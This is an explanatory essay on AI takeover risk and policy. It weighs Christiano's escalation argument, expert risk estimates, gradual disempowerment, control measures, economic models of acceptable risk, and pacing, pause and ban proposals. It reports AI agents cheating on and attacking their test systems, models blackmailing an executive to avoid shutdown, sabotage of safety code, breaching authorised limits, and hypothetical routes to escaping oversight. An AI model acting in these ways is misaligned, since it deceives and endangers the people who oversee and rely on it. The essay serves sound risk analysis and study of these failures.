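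Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published version of Christiano's lectures, writes that the incident followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are large differences, and Christiano's argument depends on them disappearing in future systems.

He asks what would happen if the same failure occurred in the AI systems of 2028. An agent that had given itself a high score could lose it if people found out, so it would benefit if they were distracted or if the tools they relied on had been tampered with. El Diario de Sonora describes his view that the AI could take over a company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, until people could no longer remove it.

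| Step in the argument | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers train models to get high scores | Standard practice |
| Models get high scores in ways developers did not intend | Observed often |
| Penalties teach some models to hide their cheating | Observed, but nobody knows how often |
| Agents attack the systems that test them | Observed in July 2026 |
| Agents act against people who could stop them | Observed in staged scenarios |
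| Agents defeat governments and companies that resist | Extrapolated |
| People can't regain control | Extrapolated |

The staged scenarios include a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's email. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an executive who planned to shut them down. The experimenters had left the models few other ways to reach their goals, so the result shows that models can behave like this, but not how often they would in normal use.

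The last two steps need much more capable systems. Spider's Web points out that such a system would have to hide its intentions for a long time, predict what its overseers would do, acquire resources and use real infrastructure, all before anyone isolated it or switched it off. A system far more capable than people would probably meet all of these conditions, so multiplying their probabilities as though they were independent is misleading. For example, if there were five conditions, each with an independent 60% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be 8%.

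In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that many people doubt a single incident could escalate in this way. He finds it plausible, but lists several better outcomes. The AI might get its high score and not care about controlling anything else. It might avoid a takeover because of the risks, or people might notice the problem in time to fix it.

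### What do the percentages mean?

When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. In mid-November he told Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He had become more worried partly because of METR's findings about Anthropic.

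The September figures include the chance that companies slow down, while the coin-flip estimate applies only if they don't, so someone could hold both views. For example, if there were a 20% chance that companies took the fastest path, with a 50% risk of takeover, and the risk on any other path were 6%, the overall risk would be about 15%.

Christiano also told his audience that the most likely cause of death for most people in the room was an AI accident. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so an AI accident would need more than a 20% chance of killing a typical listener to be likelier than cancer. (At exactly 20%, cancer would kill a quarter of the remaining 80%, or 20%.) Christiano's claim doesn't contradict the 15% because the claim covers a whole lifetime, but it requires both a high chance of takeover and a high chance that people die as a result.

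He was already this worried before the incidents of 2026. In 2023, he gave a "50/50 chance of doom" once AI reached human level, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’*. The recent evidence seems to have changed when he expects dangerous systems to arrive more than what he expects them to do.

Other experts' numbers are hard to compare with his because they describe different events. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's alignment methods, thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gives a 20% chance that AI's misalignment will make normal life impossible within one year, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı* (2026). Gary Marcus sees serious dangers from cyberattacks and biological weapons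 but no credible evidence that people will soon go extinct, according to IT之家's *前 OpenAI 研究员*. There is no record of past takeovers to check these estimates against.

### The case that everyone dies

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, go much further than Christiano. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if anyone uses today's methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at everything, everyone on Earth will die.

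They and several colleagues also set out the argument in an essay, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). The essay argues that AI won't stop improving when it reaches human level. In Go, for example, programs went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. The essay also argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal.

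The book uses human evolution to explain why the goals would be wrong. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but it gave them a desire for sex rather than a desire to spread their genes, and they later invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a similar mismatch, giving a model aims that happen to produce good behaviour during training but quite different behaviour once it has more options. A superintelligence could kill people without hating them, either by using the land and energy they need to live or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival.

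They also argue that developers would get only one chance. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but an accident with a superintelligence could leave nobody to learn from it. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but those can't show how a system will behave once it can overpower humans.

The comparison with evolution is useful but imperfect. Natural selection had no purpose or foresight, whereas developers can study a model, notice what went wrong and train it again. A system's goals could also be slightly wrong and still leave room for people. A system that cared even a little about people could probably spare them while giving up very little.

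Today's models give some reason for hope. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger (writing as evhub) called most of them "pretty well aligned". He said that if he had to choose, he would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection over what a typical person would want. But he remained very worried about future models.

People disagree about how much we can infer about future systems from this good behaviour, and this was one of the main disputes between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Current models learned much of their behaviour from human writing and human feedback. If developers use more reinforcement learning on tasks that a program scores, future models may resemble people less. Yudkowsky and Soares have identified a real danger, but to be nearly certain, as they are, they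 would need to know how minds that don't yet exist will turn out.

### Handing over decisions

People could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, fought the wars and generated most of the tax revenue, companies and governments would have less reason to serve them.

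Each step in handing decisions to AI could make sense to the person taking it. A bank that lets AI approve loans can undercut one that waits for a loan officer, and a minister who refuses AI advice may lose to an opponent who uses it. Christiano also said in his second lecture that not using AI when rivals do carries risks, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

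Human oversight can weaken in the same way, as it did among the overloaded code reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied. Someone who can properly check 50 decisions a day can check half of an agent's work if it makes 100 decisions a day, but only 0.5% if it makes 10,000. Christiano expects people to soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and to have to rely on AI to check other AI, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

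People can depend on a technology and still control it. Cities can't function without electricity, but people still decide how to run the grid. They would lose control of AI if nobody understood its decisions well enough to overrule them, or if taking those decisions back from it would cause a collapse that no government could survive.

The evidence for this route is thin. Most US income still goes to people for their work, and voters can still pass laws that companies have to obey. Kulveit and colleagues may also underestimate how long legal ownership can protect people who do no work, as it already protects many pensioners. If AI kept obeying its owners, the danger would be that too few people owned it.

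The two routes could also combine. According to The Independent, Christiano told a podcast in 2023 that AI was most likely to kill people after they had "deployed a lot of AI everywhere". A hostile system would have much less to take over if people had already given it control of power stations and the army.

### Would ordinary controls be enough?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts slow economic change, also reject the idea that safety depends on giving AI the right goals. They would rely on controls that engineers already use for unreliable machines and untrustworthy people. A company can give an agent only the access it needs, monitor what it does, require a second approval for important actions and build in a way to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to give AI important jobs only after it has done less important ones reliably,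 because an agent that ignores instructions would harm their business.

This reply is convincing for agents of roughly human ability. The agents that broke into Hugging Face caused what Christiano, in his interview with BetaKit, called "very small-scale harms", and better isolation might have prevented them. But OpenAI's controls failed even though it had more expertise and more reason to be careful than most of its customers. Controls would also become less reliable if agents were better than their overseers at finding flaws in those controls.

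The July attack was one of many reported incidents. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents" that outside evaluators would consider problematic, according to an Axios report cited by the newsletter Telling the Future. These incidents included hacking an Australian government website and stealing data from private companies.

Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This is worrying because it happened after OpenAI had spent weeks responding to the July attack. But an ordinary control also worked, since OpenAI found the problem before release and accepted a delay. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company removed the fault or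 only taught the model to pass the tests.

### Do the incidents show lasting aims?

An agent that cheats on a test may have no aim that lasts beyond the test. Most agents start each task with no memory of the last one, so an agent could follow a plan for months only if its aim were built into the model's weights or preserved in its notes. Some incidents may also have been misunderstandings. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly, and the models may have mistaken the real systems for part of the test.

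This is probably the best objection to treating the July attack as a small takeover attempt. However, some experiments suggest that learning to cheat can change a model's behavior more broadly. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. It also began to misbehave in ways they hadn't trained, and when they asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. They greatly reduced the effect by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, apparently because it no longer associated cheating with being untrustworthy.

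That experiment makes Christiano's argument more plausible, but it also shows that a fairly simple change to training can help. It doesn't show that a model would pursue one secret goal consistently for months.

Anthropic rates the risk from its current models as low. It gives two main reasons for such ratings, which it set out in detail for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It found no sign that the model consistently pursued dangerous goals, and it thought the model would struggle to do serious damage unnoticed. The second reason weakens as models improve. If models become able to avoid detection, the rating will depend mostly on whether Anthropic can tell what a model's goals are, and a model that could recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

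### How good are the methods for aligning AI?

Researchers have made some progress on detecting hidden aims. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, but it had no access to the model's weights or training data, and most outsiders lack that access too. These results are encouraging for auditors with full access, but the model was much less capable than the systems of late 2026, and the teams knew it had a hidden aim.

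Christiano regards the main methods for controlling more advanced AI as unproven, according to IT之家. These include having weaker models supervise stronger ones and monitoring a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. He expects reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he helped invent, to "break down at some point", according to BetaKit. He puts the chance that his own organisation's more theoretical approach will succeed closer to 10% than 50%.

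Patel thinks no current method has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Several methods together could do better. If three methods each had an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%. But they could all fail for the same reason, for example because a model can fool whoever is checking it. Developers would also have to know which method had worked before they relied on it.

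AI could help to develop better alignment methods. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported automated work on alignment failures in August 2026, and developers hope that AI will eventually do much of this research. It could be very useful for failures that a program can detect, because agents could try thousands of repairs and keep the ones that work. It would help much less with failures that look like success. Alignment researchers have no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically, so they would have to rely on the judgement of AI systems before they had established that those systems were trustworthy.

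### What would raise or lower the risk?

The most alarming observation would be an agent that pursued the same aim across separate tasks when doing so couldn't improve its score. If it also acquired money or computers for that aim and hid them from the people in charge, its behavior would be hard to explain as cheating on a test. If an agent interfered with people's ability to switch it off during normal work, that would also fill one of the main gaps in Christiano's argument, and even a failed attempt would be important evidence.

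It would be reassuring if more capable models cheated less on tasks they could pass only by cheating. Outsiders would need to design those tasks and keep them secret, because a developer could otherwise train its models to behave well on them. Companies should also publish how much work their agents do, so that outsiders can calculate how often incidents occur. Thirty thousand incidents would be a rate of 3% in a million tasks, but one in 100,000 in three billion tasks.

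Clean test results can't rule out rare failures. If agents completed three million realistic tests without once trying to disable oversight, a company could be 95% confident that they would try in fewer than one in a million tasks. If its agents did ten million tasks a day, that would still allow up to ten attempts a day. The company would need training that made attempts rare and, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, controls that could contain any that occurred.

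Repeating Marks and colleagues' experiment with the newest models would be especially useful. Researchers could plant aims in some of the models without telling the auditors which ones. If auditors kept finding the planted aims as models became more capable, that would be a good reason to lower the estimates. If auditors began to miss the aims, developers could no longer treat a lack of visible bad aims as evidence that a model was safe.

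## How can the promise be weighed against the dangers?

Economists infer how much people value their lives from what they pay to avoid small risks of death. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who expects weak links to slow automation, uses this method in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) to ask how large a chance of human extinction a society should accept in return for much faster growth. He calls the annual risks in his first example "completely made up", so readers can't use the model to decide whether to build advanced AI, but it does show which assumptions the answer depends on.

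### Growth against extinction

In Jones's simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

annual risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ annual growth

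With a risk of 1%, the left side is 6%, so society should go ahead, but with a risk of 2%, it is 12%, so society should stop immediately.

As people get richer, each year of life becomes worth more to them. If using the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, someone who is twice as rich gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar, and people should use the AI for 40 years. By then, consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. If γ is 2, the benefit falls to a quarter, and people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%.

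The answer changes so much because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. If γ is 2 and death counts as zero, the average American's wellbeing is 6 under Jones's assumptions, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Someone who would otherwise stay at 6 should accept at most a 14% chance (one in seven) of death to reach 7. But ordinary growth would gradually raise wellbeing towards 7 anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

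In Jones's second version, society faces a single risk when it adopts AI. He also considers AI that halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Highest acceptable risk of extinction | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
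| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. Jones discounts future wellbeing by 1% a year, and a 1% annual death rate discounts it by another 1%. If consumption stays constant, the future is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years of present wellbeing. Halving the death rate raises that to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as a certain 50, so longer life alone would justify a risk of up to 25%.

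Economists usually assume that γ is above 1, so the case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on AI's medical benefits. Paul Christiano estimates a 15% chance of losing control of AI within three years. At γ = 2, growth alone would not justify that risk, even if only half of it were a risk of extinction. The risk would be acceptable if AI also halved the death rate, but nobody has shown that it can.

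Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and he acknowledges many people would disagree. His model also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include that possibility and, after correcting an error in 2025, found that a pause is best under some assumptions.

### What does a year's delay cost?

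About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose advanced AI would have saved all of them and an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. For someone who counts only people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%.

More exactly, if a share d of people die during the year and the risk falls from p to q, waiting saves more lives when

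(1 − d) × (1 − q) > 1 − p

A smaller cut in risk is enough to justify a delay when the starting risk is high, because many of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would save everyone, and the starting risk is low | 0.75 points |
| The starting risk is 50% | 0.38 points |
| AI would prevent only a third of deaths | 0.25 points |
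| AI would add 20 years to each life | 0.25 points |
| Half of catastrophes would kill everyone and half nobody | 1.5 points |
| People born in the next century also count | 0.29 points |

For the fourth row, suppose AI would raise the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 60. Someone who dies during the delay loses 20 years, while someone who dies in a catastrophe loses 60, so the required cut is a third of 0.75. The last row assumes 130 million births a year.

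Slow clinical trials don't change the result much. If AI built in 2030 would end most deaths in 2040, AI built in 2031 would end them in 2041, and about a year's worth of people would still die because of the delay. A delay does more harm if AI would also have protected people from other dangers. For example, if AI would have removed a 0.1% annual chance of a war that kills everyone, the cut in risk needed to justify a one-year delay rises to about 0.85 percentage points.

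### Future generations

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers everyone who might ever live. He estimates that the stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ people, so each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. This seems to favor building advanced technology as fast as possible.

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years. By this reasoning, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by only about a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

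This argument depends on the view that creating a happy life is a benefit comparable to saving one, which many people reject. It also depends on giving distant years nearly full weight. If each year counts 1% less than the one before, a year's delay loses about 1% of the future's value, and the required cut rises to about one percentage point. But that discount would make a death 500 years from now count for less than a hundredth of a death today, which is hard to defend.

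Jones finds that caring more about the future can also justify enormous risks. If AI made consumption infinite and halved the death rate, a low enough discount rate would raise the acceptable risk above 90%. This is partly because he holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. More importantly, he compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, whereas Bostrom compares adopting it now with adopting it later. Anyone who cares about the distant future and can safely wait should usually prefer to wait.

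### Surgery for the living

Bostrom (2026) returned to the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this time counting only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If it gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average remaining lifespan would be about 1,400 years. Building it would then increase life expectancy unless the risk of universal death exceeded 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. If it raised the average remaining lifespan to only 60 years, the limit would be 33.3%.

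Like Jones's limits, these compare now with never. A patient who would accept a 90% risk today should still wait if a better surgeon arrives next year. Bostrom therefore lets safety research reduce the risk over time. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay depends on how much of the remaining risk researchers can eliminate each year, according to the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on a forum:

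| Share of remaining risk eliminated each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 99% | About one year |

If research achieves almost nothing, waiting isn't worth the deaths. If it works very quickly, a short wait is enough.

These delays are probably too short, because the model uses a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. That produces the right average lifespan but puts far too many deaths in the next few years. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's best delay is eight months. At the actual death rate of 0.75%, the same formula gives about 11 years, or slightly less if it accounts for today's population getting older.

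Bostrom's advice about when to pause depends less on this. He expects researchers to learn much more from a finished system than from its weaker predecessors, so he favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He would base the length of the pause on test results, so testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to delay a system that fails.

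Bostrom also points out that the best date differs between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours speed. But many old people also care about their grandchildren. Häggström, writing at 58 in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom leaves future generations out of his paper and says it doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

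### Would delay reduce the risk?

These calculations justify a delay only if companies spend the time on testing, monitoring and alignment, or governments use it to prepare. A company that stops selling its best model but keeps using it to build a more capable one delays the benefits without delaying much of the danger.

Rivals may also keep working during a pause. Suppose a careful developer's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which a year's pause would cut to 5%, while a careless rival's system has a 20% chance. If there is a 40% chance that the rival finishes first during the pause, the overall risk rises from 10% to 11% (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20%). If an agreement lowers the rival's chance of finishing first to 10%, the overall risk falls to 6.5%, so the pause makes sense only with the agreement.

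Spreading safety research may not reduce the overall risk if it makes deploying AGI look like an acceptable gamble to selfish actors sooner. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that such actors should be willing to take larger gambles than would be best for humanity.

The case for a pause also depends on whether people can end it. A government can normally lift a ban, whereas extinction is irreversible, but Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become permanent. If AI would let people live for 1,400 years, they would lose almost as many years to a permanent ban as to extinction. To make up for a 5% chance of becoming permanent, a pause would then have to cut the risk of catastrophe by nearly five extra percentage points. If AI would add only 20 years to each life, the extra cut needed would be 1.7 points.

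A pause could make the training runs that follow it more dangerous. If the compute available for the largest run kept growing 2.5-fold a year during a two-year pause, developers could use over six times as much when it ended. They would then jump to much more capable systems without having learned from the ones in between. A pause may therefore also need limits on chips, which are harder to agree on.

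### Press ahead

President Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence and calls it "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is his administration's name for AI). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that American companies must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

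The humanitarian case for speed is stronger than critics often admit. If the risk is 2% and no amount of waiting would lower it much, each year of delay could mean tens of millions of avoidable deaths. A country that stops alone may also leave the decision to someone less careful.

But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it for safety work. A company that is six months ahead and never slows down has no more time for testing than one that is level with its rivals. Pressing ahead also looks much worse if Christiano is even roughly right about the risk. If the risk is 15%, a year's delay would be justified if the work done in that year removed only about a twentieth of that risk.

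### Slow down together

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei argues that AI moves much faster than the institutions that have to respond to it. In September 2026, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

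Pacing is attractive because it fits most of the calculations above. People alive today could still benefit, and researchers would have time to study powerful systems once they exist. The difficulty is defining a pace that companies can measure and their competitors will accept.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on how well their base models predict text, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI better. OpenAI's recent model has a prediction loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, according to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. He hasn't said what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

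Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose OpenAI's model has a loss of 0.76 on each of 100 tokens, or 76 in total. If Anthropic split the same passage into 130 tokens, an equally good model would have a loss of only 0.58 per token and appear to be far beyond the limit. Measuring loss per character would fix most of this problem.

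Progress after pretraining is harder to account for. Since the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have done little to hold back reasoning models. Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that someone could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so could stay within the limit. They think the proposal would help, though less than other ways of pacing AI, and would work best alongside other measures.

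Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and the Associated Press reported another pause in training its latest models in September. A two-week pause in all AI development would have to cut the risk by only 0.03 points to be worthwhile. A pause at one company does much less, because its rivals can continue.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force. According to TheZvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that Pachocki's measure could help the companies meet their commitment to common safety standards. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* casts doubt on whether Anthropic, now answerable to public shareholders, or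 the developers of open-weight models will accept a limit. One holdout could make it very expensive for the others to comply.

### Stop until someone shows it is safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computers needed to build it, and research into better methods. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has also called for an urgent pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

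The argument for a ban is that developers should have to show superintelligence is safe before they build it, just as drug companies have to show a new drug is safe before they sell it, because a mistake could kill people who never agreed to take the risk. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence built with today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone, a ban is better than continuing, however many people AI could otherwise save.

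At lower risks, the deaths that would occur during a long ban matter. At the current death rate, about 14% of people now alive would die during a 20-year ban. For someone who counts only people now alive and thinks AI would save them, the ban could make sense only if the starting risk were above 14%. If the risk started at 15%, research during the ban would have to cut it to about 1%. If it started at 50%, a cut to about 42% would be enough. For someone who also counts future generations, a much smaller reduction would justify the ban.

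A ban would also need a standard for proving safety that developers could meet. Passing tests can't rule out rare failures, so the ban would never end if governments demanded certainty, but they might approve a dangerous system if they accepted ordinary test results. Bostrom worries that countries could cheat or exempt their armed forces, and that enforcing a ban could require a very intrusive state.

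### Build resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments should base their policy on one forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm, and learning more before taking drastic measures. They worry that keeping AI in a few hands would create single points of failure and concentrate power.

Many such measures are useful whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2050. Hospitals benefit from backups and faster security repairs even if AI progress stops tomorrow. According to TheZvi, the United States now has a national policy on nucleic acid screening, which means checking synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Such screening would hinder terrorists whether or not they used AI.

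However, resilience takes time to build, and fast AI progress could outpace it. It also works best against disasters that leave most people alive and institutions functioning. Better backups would not save people from a superintelligence that could defeat all their defences. If progress is very fast, the time needed to build resilience is a good reason to slow down, but resilience would be a poor substitute for slowing down.

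### What have governments agreed?

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). After their summit that month, both governments announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the channel was not yet working in mid-November and that senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly.

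Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but neither government put this in a written statement. Before the meeting, he had said the two countries would work out how to share methods of testing advanced systems.

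Shared tests would let each government check for itself some of the other's claims about danger. A working incident channel could stop either government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. But three days before the summit, Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The restrictions may slow China down, but they may also make it less willing to accept a joint limit.

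Congress may try to go further. Democrats won the midterm elections, and some lawmakers want a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy, though Trump still opposes broad restrictions. The published terms of the talks with China don't limit how capable a system either country may train.
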